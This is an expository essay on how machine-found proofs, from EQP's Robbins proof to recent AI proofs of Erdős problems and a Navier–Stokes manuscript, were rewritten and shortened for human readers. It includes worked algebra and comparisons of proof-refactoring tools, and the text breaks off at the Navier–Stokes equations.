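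Matching is awkward because the terms of a sum can come in any order. A program that treats commutativity as an ordinary equation generates many needless rearrangements, and a sum of five different terms has 120 orderings. EQP instead used associative-commutative unification, a matching procedure with both laws built in, so it could store each sum in one standard form. However, two expressions can then match in very many ways. Matching `x + y` against a sum of three fixed terms gives six possibilities, since *x* can take any one or any two of the terms and *y* takes the rest. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives a larger example, in which `x + x + x` and `y + z + u + v` match in 1,044,569 ways. A heuristic that kept only the simplest matches cut this to 139, though it could in principle have discarded every route to a proof.

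EQP kept the search down in three other ways:

- *Simplification.* Once EQP had an equation with one side larger than the other, it could replace the larger expression by the smaller one wherever it turned up. The replacement by *y* above is an example.
- *A ban on some replacements.* When EQP filled in a letter with some expression, it did not go on to rewrite the inside of that expression, because it could have done so earlier. Hurd calls this the basic strategy.
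- *A weight limit.* EQP threw away any equation above a set size. If the limit is too low, it can remove a stage that the proof needs, and if it is too high, the program drowns in long equations.

### What McCune did between runs

McCune did not know which settings would work for EQP. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes a 1997 conference paper in which McCune wrote that "it was not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He ran the program many times, watching the output and adjusting the search parameters between runs, to get what he called a well-behaved search.

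He varied the matching heuristic, the basic strategy, the limit on equation size, and the rule for choosing which equations to combine next. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, adapted from an article by McCune, reports fourteen searches of several days each, about five weeks of computer time in total. The successful search had a weight limit of 70 and used both the heuristic and the basic strategy. According to *breakthrough in AI*, a December 1996 online post that quotes the New York Times, McCune started it on October 2 and EQP found the proof on October 10. The search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory. Beeson adds that the job was running in the background and nobody noticed for a day that it had finished. McCune (1997), the chapter introducing EQP in *33 Basic Test Problems*, still describes the Robbins problem as open.

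The choices McCune made throughout were about how to search. He did not know the proof, and none of his settings contained a hint about which expressions would turn out to be *c* and *d*. He could therefore explain why he had changed a weight limit, but he had no more insight into the resulting equations than any other reader.

### Twelve steps

The October proof reached `n(c + d) = n(c)` and relied on Winker's results for the rest. The journal version, in McCune's *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, goes on to `c + d = c`, so it needs only the easier of Winker's two results. McCune also provides input files and proofs. Beeson puts EQP's proof at fifteen lines. The journal version takes twelve steps from Robbins's equation, not counting the reordering of sums.

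The equation derived above is one of the twelve. Four steps further on comes this one, where `2y` is short for `y + y`, `p` for `n(n(x) + y)` and `q` for `n(y + z)`:

`n(n(n(n(p + x + 2y) + p + q + z) + z + u) + n(q + u)) = u`

Written out in full, the left side has eleven *n*'s, and all of them collapse to *u*. To get the next equation, a reader has to put `3x` for *x*, `x` for *y*, `2x` for *z* and `n(n(3x) + x)` for *u*, and then simplify with an earlier equation. Five steps after that, the proof ends:

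`n(n(3x) + x) + 2x = 2x`

This is the pair that Winker asked for, with `c = 2x` and `d = n(n(3x) + x)`. Any *x* will do.

If `+` means ordinary "or" and `n` means "not", then `3x` is "x or x or x", which is just *x*. So `n(3x) + x` means "not x or x", which is always true, and its negation, *d*, is always false. EQP had built an expression that equals zero in Boolean algebra and shown that adding it to `2x` changes nothing.

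That explains what the proof constructs, but only with hindsight, since the meaning of *d* depends on laws that the proof hasn't established yet. It doesn't explain how anyone could have found the proof, why it uses three copies of *x* when one would have the same meaning, or why it goes through an expression with eleven negations to reach one with two. None of the intermediate equations has an obvious purpose before the last few lines, and a reader who has confirmed all twelve steps would still struggle to state the main idea or say what to try first on a similar problem.

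A good part of this comes from how EQP searched. A person who writes `n(n(3x) + x)` in a proof usually has a reason and tells the reader. EQP combined equations according to their size and its selection rules, so the proof is whatever path happened to lead from the starting assumptions to a contradiction. The proof leaves out the failed attempts and abandoned equations, which might have shown why shorter routes don't work.

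### How Otter checked it

"Proofs found by programs are always questionable," McCune wrote on his 1996 web page. His remedy was for the theorem prover to write out a proof object, which records every step explicitly, and for a separate program, simple enough for people to read in full, to check it. Today's proof assistants use kernels in a similar way.

EQP could not yet produce proof objects, so McCune used its proof to guide Otter, an older and more general Argonne prover that could. Otter treated commutativity and associativity as ordinary axioms, so it had to spell out the reorderings that EQP's matching had left implicit. For the journal version, Otter worked from a list of 40 formulas based on EQP's proof, so it had almost nothing to search for. The small checking program accepted the resulting proof object. McCune had Winker's results checked in the same way because the solution depended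 on them.

The certificate is for Otter's proof, not EQP's. The same gap exists between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, but here it is harmless, because the two proofs differ mostly in the order of sums and anyone can compare them in an afternoon. The meaning of the formal statement was also clear, since it consists of a few equations that don't rely on any definitions.

Mathematicians also checked the proof by hand, and it caused much less controversy than the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. In that proof a computer had worked through 1,476 cases, a calculation nobody could read through, and the journal's editors had required an independent program to confirm the result.

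People could read EQP's proof, but according to McCune's encyclopedia entry, mathematicians and logicians who studied EQP's proofs carefully gained little insight into the problem. As of 2000, every known proof of the Robbins conjecture was based on EQP's, including those that people had rewritten for human readers.

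## How the Robbins proof was rewritten for human readers

People began rewriting EQP's proof within a few months, and they went about it in quite different ways. Some wrote out what EQP had left implicit, others introduced abbreviations or a new notation, and one author joined the scattered pieces into a single argument. Three lines from the start of the proof are enough to compare the techniques:

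- A: `n(n(x + y) + n(n(x) + y)) = y`
- B: `n(n(x + y + n(n(x) + y)) + y) = n(n(x) + y)`
- C: `n(n(x + 2y + n(n(x) + y)) + n(n(x) + y)) = y`

Line A is Robbins's equation with its letters renamed. EQP derived B and C from it as the second and third of its twelve steps.

### Writing out the substitutions

An EQP proof records which earlier lines each new line comes from, but the reader has to work out what to substitute for the variables. Finding a substitution can take much longer than checking it. In *Proof of Robbins' Conjecture*, Fitelson (1997) used Mathematica, a program for symbolic algebra, to find the substitutions. He dated his notebook January 20, 1997, about three months after EQP's run. MathWorld also lists a ten-page article he wrote on the method in 1998.

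Line C shows what a replay of this kind adds. Write line A with *a* and *b* for its letters:

`n(n(a + b) + n(n(a) + b)) = b`

Now put `x + y + n(n(x) + y)` for *a* and `y` for *b*:

`n(n(x + 2y + n(n(x) + y)) + n(n(x + y + n(n(x) + y)) + y)) = y`

The second term inside the outer *n* is the left side of line B, so replacing it with `n(n(x) + y)` gives line C.

A computer algebra system can do all of this without mistakes, including sorting sums. Other mathematicians verified the whole proof by hand, so Fitelson's view that this was nearly impossible seems too strong. Some steps are certainly unpleasant, though, such as one that replaces a single letter with the sum `n(n(3x) + x) + 2x`.

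When every substitution is written out, a reader can check the proof at a steady pace, but she still won't know why anyone would choose those substitutions.

The logician Stanley Burris called his version of the proof "anthropomorphized". McCune's journal article cites correspondence with Burris from November 1996, a month after EQP finished. Marciszewski mentions an attempt to automate the rewriting with ILF, a system with tools for restructuring and presenting the output of several theorem provers. Its developers applied it to Otter's version of the proof.

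### Naming the expression that keeps coming back

The expression `n(n(x) + y)` occurs once in line A, twice in line B and twice in line C. Bernd Ingo Dahn gave it a name. His revision of the proof takes up seven pages of the *Journal of Algebra* for 1998, and Grabowski (2001), in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, restated its lemmas for the proof checker Mizar. Dahn writes

`δ(a, b) = n(n(a) + b)`

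In ordinary logic, `δ(a, b)` means "*a* but not *b*". If *a* is "speaks French" and *b* is "speaks German", then `δ(a, b)` describes people who speak French but not German. Robbins's equation becomes `δ(a + b, δ(a, b)) = b`. If you take everyone who speaks French or German and remove those who speak French but not German, the German speakers remain. A proof about Robbins algebras can't rely on this reading, but it helps readers remember the equation.

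The equation also works as a rule for making new equations:

**Swap rule.** If `δ(a, b) = c`, then `δ(a + b, c) = b`.

Here are the three lines again, in EQP's form and with δ. The letter *c* is short for `δ(x, y)`.

| Line | EQP's form | With δ |
|---|---|---|
| A | `n(n(x + y) + n(n(x) + y)) = y` | `δ(x + y, c) = y` |
| B | `n(n(x + y + n(n(x) + y)) + y) = n(n(x) + y)` | `δ(x + y + c, y) = c` |
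| C | `n(n(x + 2y + n(n(x) + y)) + n(n(x) + y)) = y` | `δ(x + 2y + c, c) = y` |

In the right-hand column, each line is the swap rule applied to the line before it, so the long substitution in the replay is no longer needed. A reader can also continue the sequence without help, since the next line has to be `δ(x + 2y + 2c, y) = c`.

Dahn applies this to a single element. Let `x₀ = δ(x, x)`, which ought to be zero, since it means "*x* but not *x*". Let `x₁`, `x₂`, `x₃` and `x₄` stand for `x₀` plus one, two, three and four copies of *x*. Starting from the definition of `x₀`, the swap rule gives these in turn:

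- `δ(2x, x₀) = x`
- `δ(x₂, x) = x₀`
- `δ(x₃, x₀) = x`
- `δ(x₃ + x₀, x) = x₀`
- `δ(x₁ + x₃, x₀) = x`

The last line uses the fact that `x₃ + x₀ + x` and `x₁ + x₃` both equal the sum of two copies of `x₀` and four of *x*.

The swap rule alone doesn't seem to be enough to finish. Dahn also needs `δ(x₃, x) = x₀`, which has the same `x₃` as the third line but takes away *x* instead of `x₀`. One way to get it is to take EQP's equation with eleven negations, substitute *x* for each of *x*, *y* and *z* and `x₀` for *u*, and simplify with two earlier equations. Two more swaps then give `δ(x₁ + x₃, x) = x₀`.

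Now `x₃` and `x₁ + x₃` behave alike. Taking *x* away from either leaves `x₀`, and taking `x₀` away from either leaves *x*. Dahn uses this to prove that *n* sends both to the same element. Let

`β = n(x₃) + n(x₁ + x₃) + x`

and apply the swap rule with `n(x₁ + x₃) + x` for *a* and `n(x₃)` for *b*. By definition, `n(n(x₁ + x₃) + x)` is `δ(x₁ + x₃, x)`, which is `x₀`. So

`δ(a, b) = n(x₀ + n(x₃)) = δ(x₃, x₀) = x`

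and the swap rule says that `δ(β, x) = n(x₃)`. The same argument with `x₃` and `x₁ + x₃` exchanged gives `δ(β, x) = n(x₁ + x₃)`. The left sides are identical, so `n(x₃ + x₁) = n(x₃)`, which is Winker's condition `n(c + d) = n(c)`.

The abbreviations shorten the equations and also organize them into one rule that a person can apply repeatedly, one extra lemma that needs separate work, and a short symmetrical argument at the end. However, the lemmas that Grabowski credits to Dahn prove only Winker's weaker condition, so a complete proof still needs the harder of Winker's two results. The extra lemma also has no obvious motive except that the ending requires it.

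### Replacing the symbols with boxes

Louis Kauffman, a mathematician at the University of Illinois Chicago, changed the notation itself. He drew on *Laws of Form*, a 1969 book by G. Spencer-Brown. A box around an expression means "not", and two expressions side by side mean "or". *Box Algebra, Boundary Mathematics*, a dialogue between "Lou" and "George" on Kauffman's website, points out that ordinary parentheses can stand in for the boxes. Lines A, B and C then become:

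- A: `((x y) ((x) y)) = y`
- B: `((x y ((x) y)) y) = ((x) y)`
- C: `((x y y ((x) y)) ((x) y)) = y`

In *The Robbins problem*, Kauffman (2001) claims that a suitable change of notation gives people access to a domain that had been accessible only to computers. He adds that a change of notation can matter as much as a change of language. His paper is 27 pages long, much longer than EQP's proof, but it also explains the notation.

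Part of the claim holds up well. The order of things inside a box on a flat page carries no meaning, so commutativity and associativity need no steps. *Metamath derivations of the Primary Algebra from G. Spencer-Brown’s Laws of Form* shows how much this can save. Metamath, another proof checker, needs its input as a line of text, so the derivations have to justify every change of order. One equation takes 41 steps, or 11 in a condensed version that leaves out rearrangements and routine replacements. The web page calls long unabridged proofs "practically unreadable".

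Kauffman's boxes save less when compared with EQP's own output, because EQP had already built commutativity and associativity into its matching. Line C has six *n*'s in EQP's form and six boxes in Kauffman's, and the reader still has to find the same substitution to produce it. Dahn's δ, an abbreviation within the old notation, removes more of the difficulty in these three lines.

The notation also has a trap. In Spencer-Brown's system an empty space is a legitimate expression, and putting nothing next to *x* leaves *x* unchanged. That makes the empty space a zero, and a Robbins algebra with a zero is easily shown to be Boolean. Deleting *y* from line A gives

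`((x) ((x))) =`

with nothing on the right. The Metamath derivations use this move to get from Robbins's equation to Huntington's in three short proofs of 7, 14 and 10 lines. Anyone who took them for a solution of the Robbins problem would be badly misled, and a footnote warns that they are no alternative to the 1996 proof. The same footnote says that Kauffman's derivation does not assume the empty space. His proof therefore avoids the trap, but its readers have to remember never to leave a box empty.

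Kauffman's claim that only computers had access to the domain is hard to accept. Winker worked on it by hand in the 1980s, and Fitelson and Dahn had published their accounts in ordinary notation before 2001. Kauffman's evidence is his own exposition. A proper test would give readers the same steps in either ordinary notation or Kauffman's and see which readers could continue the proof.

### One proof in one notation

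Readers who followed EQP's proof in any of these versions still had to find Winker's results elsewhere. In *Robbins Algebra* (June 2002), Veroff wrote that, as far as he knew, presentations still consisted of several proofs in sequence. He gave a single Otter derivation of Huntington's equation. McCune had already extracted a direct proof of that equation from the same EQP search that produced his journal version.

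A single derivation is convenient for a proof checker, but it removes the landmarks that help a reader follow the argument. A. Mann's *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (2003) kept the landmarks and put every part into one notation. Wampler-Doty (2026), in a work with the same title, formalizes Mann's proof in the proof checker Isabelle. The Archive of Formal Proofs lists this work under Doty (2010), so it is older than the 2026 date suggests.

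Mann's proof stays close to McCune's. In the Isabelle file, the lemmas `mann0` to `mann10` and then the theorem `mann` are EQP's twelve equations in order. Line B is `mann1`, and line C is `mann2`. The reader gains the part of the argument after the twelfth equation, `n(n(3x) + x) + 2x = 2x`. Wampler-Doty divides the argument into six "movements", the first of which is that equation.

The next part of the proof finds an element that doesn't change when added to itself. It builds increasingly complex elements from the expressions in the twelfth equation until it reaches one, γ, for which the sum of six copies equals the sum of three. Let ρ be the sum of three copies of γ. Then `ρ + ρ` is six copies, which equals three copies, so `ρ + ρ = ρ`. The proof then shows that `n(ρ + n(ρ))` is a zero, meaning that adding it to any element leaves that element unchanged. The rest follows the familiar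 route through `n(n(x)) = x` to Huntington's equation.

So the second half has a simple strategy, which is to build a zero from whatever is available and then use it. The individual elements are still just as strange, and Wampler-Doty names the intermediate ones `secret-object1` to `secret-object5`.

A formal proof also omits different details than a textbook does. The Isabelle proof of line B is one command, `metis`, followed by the names of Robbins's equation and the two laws for reordering sums. `metis` is an automatic prover that finds the substitution by itself and doesn't show it, so a reader who wants to see it faces the same problem Fitelson did. Wampler-Doty does write out the details for `mann6`, the step in which 3*x* first appears. One part of that proof is a chain of nine equalities, only one of which uses an earlier equation from the proof. The other eight reorder sums or replace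 3*x* + 2*x* with 5*x*.

Isabelle checked the code, but the plain-English outline in the same file doesn't quite match it. According to the outline, the fourth movement derives `x + x = x` for every *x*. The code for Robbins algebras has no such lemma and goes directly from the zero to `n(n(x)) = x`. The law `x + x = x` then follows from a separate part of the file about Huntington's equation. The slip is harmless, but even here a reader has to compare the explanation with the proof.

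### Applying the five tests

Readers can clearly follow each step of the rewritten proofs. With Fitelson's substitutions or Dahn's swap rule, a patient reader can check any of the twelve equations with pencil and paper. Grabowski and Wampler-Doty also used software to check versions based on the revised accounts, so the machine-checked proofs are now much closer to the ones people read.

A fair attempt at stating the main idea of Dahn's half of the proof would be "Keep applying Robbins's equation to a single element until two different sums give the same results, then show that *n* has the same value for both sums." For the other half, it would be "build a zero". A reader of EQP's output could not have stated either idea.

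The rewritten lemmas make it possible to work out why the special terms appear, 3*x* in particular. Suppose *i*, *j* and *k* copies of one element replace *x*, *y* and *z* in EQP's equation with eleven negations. The first of the twelve equations can simplify the result only if the numbers of copies match, which requires *i* + *j* = 2*k*. The next step in EQP's proof also needs *i* = *j* + *k*. Together these give *k* = 2*j* and *i* = 3*j*. The smallest solution is *i* = 3, *j* = 1, *k* = 2, which gives the 3*x*, *x* and 2*x* that EQP substituted.

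The calculation also explains a difference between the two versions. Dahn's extra lemma needs only *i* + *j* = 2*k*, so one copy of each is enough.

This reason explains why three copies work once the long equation is given, but not why anyone would write down that equation.

Dahn's version does best at helping readers predict what comes next. Someone who knows the swap rule can produce line C from line B without having seen line C, and can also say where a shortcut would fail. For example, ending the proof with 2*x* in place of `x₃` would require `δ(2x, x) = x₀`, but the swaps provide only `δ(2x, x₀) = x`.

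Grabowski based a formal proof on Dahn's article, and Wampler-Doty based one on Mann's. This is some evidence that each account was complete enough for another person to reconstruct the argument, but a person can also complete a formal proof by letting a tool like `metis` fill the gaps.

There is little sign that anyone has used the swap rule on a new problem. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* says that the theorem has a few theoretical applications, to the size of axiom systems, and no practical ones that the laboratory knew of. Those applications use the theorem itself, not the rewritten proof. An online portal that links related mathematical papers connects McCune's article mostly to work on automated reasoning, such as theories of search strategy and programs that search for finite models. The only title listed there that concerns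 Robbins algebras is Dahn's revision, though the list can't show that the swap rule never helped anybody.

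## Shortening and explaining small machine proofs

It took several people several years to make EQP's proof reasonably readable. One person can often do the same for a recent machine proof of modest size in days or weeks. Programs can also shorten proofs, but a shorter proof isn't always easier to understand.

### A law that leaves room for only one element

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to try out large-scale collaboration with proof checkers. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that volunteers took 4,694 short algebraic laws and determined which laws imply which others. Lean checked the answers to all of the roughly 22 million questions. The laws describe a set with one operation that combines two elements *x* and *y* into a third, written `xy`. Nothing else is assumed about the operation, so `xy` may differ from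 `yx`, and moving brackets may change the result.

Law 1689 says that, for all *x*, *y* and *z*,

`x = (yx)((xz)z)`

Any set that obeys the law E1689 has only one element. Every known proof of this had come from a computer search. The project's web page *Implications between selected laws* gives one as a bare chain of 14 equations, the eighth of which contains 18 multiplications. In *Alternative proofs of E1689⊢E2*, a thread on the project's forum, Le Floch (2025) described the existing proof as basically translated prover output "with zero insight". On May 9, 2025, he posted a readable proof, having taken the initial idea for some of its lemmas from prover9, the successor to McCune's Otter.

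Le Floch writes `S_z(x)` for `(xz)z` and `f(x, y)` for `x S_y(x)`. The law becomes `x = (yx) S_z(x)`. In words, multiplying any product that ends in *x* on the right by any `S_z(x)` gives *x*.

His strategy is to find, for each element *a*, an element *e* with `S_e(a) = a`. Setting *x* = *a* and *z* = *e* in the law then gives `a = (ya)a` for all *a* and *y*. So `(xz)z` always equals *z*, and the law reduces to `x = (yx)z`, which means that a product of this form always equals its middle letter. The product `((da)c)b` therefore equals *c*. But `(da)c` equals *a*, so the same product also equals `ab`. Hence `ab = c` for all *a*, *b* and *c*, so all elements are equal.

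Finding *e* takes three lemmas. Here is the first in full.

**Lemma 1.** `S_b(a) = a f(b, c)` for all *a*, *b* and *c*.

- Let `x = S_b(a)`. By the law, any product that ends in *a*, times *x*, gives *a*. For instance, `(aa)x = a`.
- Apply the law to *x* itself, with `aa` for *y*. This gives `x = ((aa)x) S_z(x)`, and so `x = a S_z(x)`, or `x = a((xz)z)`, for every *z*.
- Since *z* is still free, choose `z = S_c(b)`. The reason is that *x* is `(ab)b`, a product that ends in *b*, so the law gives `xz = b`.
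- What remains is `x = a(bz) = a(b S_c(b)) = a f(b, c)`.

The second lemma reuses the equation `x = a S_z(x)`. It gives `f(x, z) = x S_z(x) = (a S_z(x)) S_z(x)`, which has the form `S_d(a)` with `d = S_z(x)`.

For the third, the law gives `a = ((aa)a) S_b(a)`. By Lemma 1, `S_b(a)` equals `a f(x, z)`, which by the second lemma is `a S_d(a)`, or `f(a, d)`. Also by Lemma 1, `(aa)a`, which is `S_a(a)`, equals `a f(a, d)`. So `a = (a f(a, d)) f(a, d)`, and `e = f(a, d)` is the partner.

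The old chain already contains some of this. Its first equation is `x = a S_z(x)` with the abbreviations written out, its third is Lemma 1, and its thirteenth is `(xy)y = y`, from which the ending follows. But nothing in the chain marks these three as more important than the other eleven. Le Floch names two expressions and explains what they are for.

The day after Le Floch posted his proof, Tao used AI tools to formalize it in Lean in 48 minutes. He wrote that he had been justifying individual lines "without any conception of the big picture".

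### What one reader recovered from Aristotle's proof

Erdős problem 728 asks how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* when *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto obtained a solution from two AI systems. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, and Aristotle, a Lean prover from Harmonic, used it to produce a formal proof. The first attempt answered only one reading of a vaguely worded question, so Barreto asked for more and got a proof of the version the Erdős problems forum had settled on. Another participant, Boris Alexeev, then ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it.

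Sothanaphan (2026) turned the simplified file into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. ChatGPT wrote much of the text. Sothanaphan rewrote parts of it and checked everything to roughly the standard he would apply to a journal submission.

The theorem is that the excess *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be as large as any chosen multiple of log *n*, for infinitely many *n*. Setting *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k* reduces the problem to whether the binomial coefficient "*m* + *k* choose *k*" divides "2*m* choose *m*". Comparing how many times each prime *p* divides the two numbers is enough to decide this.

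By an old rule, Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime *p* divides "2*m* choose *m*" is the number of carries when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. For example, with *m* = 5 and *p* = 3, the sum is 12 + 12 in base 3, and both columns carry. "10 choose 5" is 252, which 3 divides exactly twice.

A suitable *m* therefore needs many carries in every small base, which happens if many of its digits are at least half the base. It must also avoid "spikes", where one of the numbers *m* + 1 to *m* + *k* is a multiple of an unusually high power of *p*. Primes larger than 2*k* need no separate check, because a spike there forces enough carries to offset it. For the remaining primes, the proof counts the numbers from *M* to 2*M* that fail either condition for at least one prime. When *M* is large, these numbers don't fill the interval, so at least one suitable *m* is left.

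Much of this outline is visible in the names in Aristotle's file, such as `lemma_forced_carries_smallp`, `lemma_spike_count_bound` and `lemma_good_m_exists_any_c`. EQP's equations had no names. The difference probably arises because Aristotle started from an argument in words and could copy its human-style structure.

Sothanaphan kept most of that structure and published a table that matches each of his 14 lemmas to its place in the code. He included one lemma only for comparison, because the Lean file uses it but his argument does not. He also made Lemma 4 a separate result, though in the code it was part of another lemma's proof. By this lemma, if *p* divides the product (*m* + 1)…(*m* + *k*) more times than it divides *k*!, the surplus is at most the number of times *p* divides some single factor.

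Carl Pomerance had used the same carry method in 2015 for a related problem. When forum participants asked him about the new proof, he replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his argument and adding a lemma, which was the same as Lemma 4.

The idea in this proof also transferred to other problems better than those in the Robbins rewritings did. Tao noticed that one inequality in the count was the main constraint, and that it allows *k* to be far larger than log *n*. AI systems solved Erdős problems 729 and 401 within the next week, and people then saw that modifications of this argument solve both. Sothanaphan extracted a single theorem that covers all three problems. Because the AI systems found the new solutions first, this is better evidence that the idea transfers than that a human reader transferred it.

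### Shortening proofs automatically

Training usually rewards an AI prover for a correct proof, regardless of its length. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which had 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the informal proof.

Their system first runs a linter, a program that deletes commands that do nothing. A language model with 7 billion parameters then proposes shorter versions, usually 64 at a time. Lean rejects the invalid ones, the shortest valid version becomes the new starting point, and the cycle repeats. To train the model, Gu and colleagues had it shorten 145,000 proofs, then trained it on the valid results that were at least 20 percent shorter. They did this for three rounds, and no one had to write examples by hand.

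Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, use a general-purpose language model to edit the proofs, with no extra training. They collected 9,237 shortening strategies, each with a note on when to use it and which Lean versions it works in, and trained a separate search model to find strategies that fit the proof. The general-purpose model then plans the edits, makes them and repairs whatever Lean rejects. The table shows the average reduction in length, measured in tokens, which are roughly the words and symbols of the code.

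| Proofs | Gu and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly school competition problems | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| PutnamBench, university competition problems | 57.2% | 70.4% |
| Four long proofs from IMO 2025 | 44% to 54% each | not tested |
| Research projects written in Lean | not tested | over 20% |

Both systems started from the same miniF2F and PutnamBench proofs but used different models and computing budgets. The drop from the top of the table to the research proofs at the bottom is probably more informative than the gap between the columns, because those are the proofs people most want to understand.

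*Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, November 2026) describes a system that aims for both short code and fast checking. It won the open-source track of a competition on 60 problems. The system keeps an edit only if the score improves and Lean accepts the proof in every required version.

### Why the shortest proof may not be the clearest

Le Floch mentions that `egg`, a Lean tactic for equations, proves the result about law 1689 with no guidance. That proof is much shorter than his three lemmas, but a reader would learn from it only that the theorem is true. Later in the same thread, Tao described a proof of another implication, from law 650, that consisted of 65 lines of `by grind` (a call to another automatic tactic) with one gap left. Buzzard had just said that the real challenge was a "human-understandable" proof, and Tao asked whether this one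 would count as human-readable.

Short code can also require a long calculation. Gu and colleagues found that most shortened proofs ran faster, but a few ran much slower, usually because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brute-force check of many cases.

In *Proof-Refactor*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reorganize proofs without aiming to shorten them. One example is a 1968 Putnam problem about sets of rational numbers. Such a set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The problem is to show that for any list of compact sets *K*₁, *K*₂, …, some compact set doesn't fit inside any of them. The idea is to choose a point *q*ₙ outside each *K*ₙ so that the points converge to 0. These points together with 0 form a compact set that doesn't fit inside any *K*ₙ.

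The machine's proof took 86 lines and mixed this idea with a long argument, from first principles, that the set is compact. An ordinary AI refactoring moved the long argument almost unchanged into a helper lemma, for a total of 84 lines. Fu and colleagues' system instead proved two general facts: every nonempty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set, and a sequence whose *n*th term lies within 1/(*n* + 1) of a point converges to that point. Mathlib already had the rest. The result took 52 lines, and the idea is visible in the main proof.

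Here the clearer proof was also shorter, but on 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, the shorter proofs scored lower for readability. Fu and colleagues' system cut 4.5 percent of the words and scored 4.26, while the ordinary refactoring cut 8.3 percent and scored 3.99. An AI model gave those scores. It agreed with human reviewers about which version was better on 75 percent of 28 problems, which isn't much above the 50 percent expected by chance. On one subset, the system also lost more comparisons than it won, even though its average score was higher. I would put more weight on the 1968 example, which a reader can judge directly.

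### A working procedure

These cases suggest five steps for someone who has a short machine proof and wants to explain it.

1. Remove the steps that the proof doesn't use. Start at the last line, mark everything it relies on, and work backwards. A linter can do part of this. Deleting too much causes an error in Lean straight away. The quieter sign of failure is a proof that gets shorter but takes longer to check, since a brute-force calculation has probably replaced an argument.

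2. Name the lemmas and the expressions that keep coming back. A useful lemma makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the rest of the proof. If the only natural name for it is a number, or if its assumptions read like a list copied from the middle of the argument, the cut is in the wrong place. Generality can go too far, though. Fu and colleagues warn that their system may throw out useful lemmas because they are specific to one problem.

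3. Restore the reasons for choices. Le Floch (2025), in *Human-understandable proof of 650 =⇒ x ⋄ y = x*, his answer to Buzzard's challenge, announces the plan at the start. He will prove equations of the form *AB* = *A*, with *A* and *B* less and less related, until `xy = x` is left. Before his trickiest substitution, he points out that two earlier equations multiply similar factors in opposite orders, so it pays to make those factors equal. A reason fails if it would support a choice that doesn't work. In Lemma 1 above, "*z* should be some `S`" is a bad reason, because `z = S_c(a)` fits it equally well and the law doesn't simplify the result.

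4. Compare the proof with known ones. For problem 728, Pomerance's bounds came out slightly better than Sothanaphan's. The loss came from counting only digits that force a carry by themselves. In base 3 that is the digit 2, one digit in three, but a 1 also carries when a carry arrives from the right. Counting those as well raises the average to one half, and Sothanaphan, working with ChatGPT, then matched Pomerance's constants. The comparison is unfinished if two proofs give different bounds and nobody can point to the step responsible.

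5. Check again after every edit, and treat the code and the prose as separate things to check. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that simplifies Lean code: never change what a proof proves, and look for errors after each edit. Prose has no such alarm. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes mathematicians who found a gap in ChatGPT's draft after Aristotle had already finished the formal proof. They translated the Lean code back into words and discovered that Aristotle had repaired the faulty construction, so they used its version in the paper.

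Formalizing the finished prose is the best test of it, but the prover may replace a wrong step with a correct one, as GPT-6 Astra did with the faulty factorization. This would be especially easy under law 1689, which makes every equation between elements true, so a tactic like `egg` could prove a mistaken line directly from the law. A test of the explanation should therefore give the prover, for each line, only the facts that line cites.

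## Two proofs too long to read: Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

One patient reader can read all of 14 equations or 14 lemmas. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript of September 8, 2026 has 166 dense pages, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived as 17.4 million lines of code. People had to look for the ideas in both without a readable account to start from.

### OpenAI's 166 pages

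OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that 100 of them started with the Euler equations, which leave out friction, and that the agents found a blow-up in them after about 50 hours. This persuaded OpenAI that the harder problem was within reach. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. NPR estimates the cost at $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, while OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

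Two weeks after the manuscript's release, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it was still very hard to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could help the field after some serious rewriting. He complained that nothing in the paper distinguished the important parts from the routine ones or showed how one idea led to another. Readers of EQP's twelve equations had the same trouble on a much smaller scale.

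Specialists did have some related work to orient them. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes a line of human work on blow-ups driven by an outside force. Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, for example, had produced one for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, using a force too rough for the Clay problem. Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had been following the same broad approach as OpenAI, released three rough drafts the night before OpenAI's announcement. The drafts total about 245 pages, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*. They treat related equations with a smooth force, including the Euler equations and the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids whose density varies. Buckmaster admitted to NPR that AI had heavily influenced these papers and that they weren't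 well written either, but said the introduction contained all the key ideas.

### A flow that makes its own ripples

The Navier–Stokes equations balance the pushes on each small piece of fluid:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν Δ*u* + *f*

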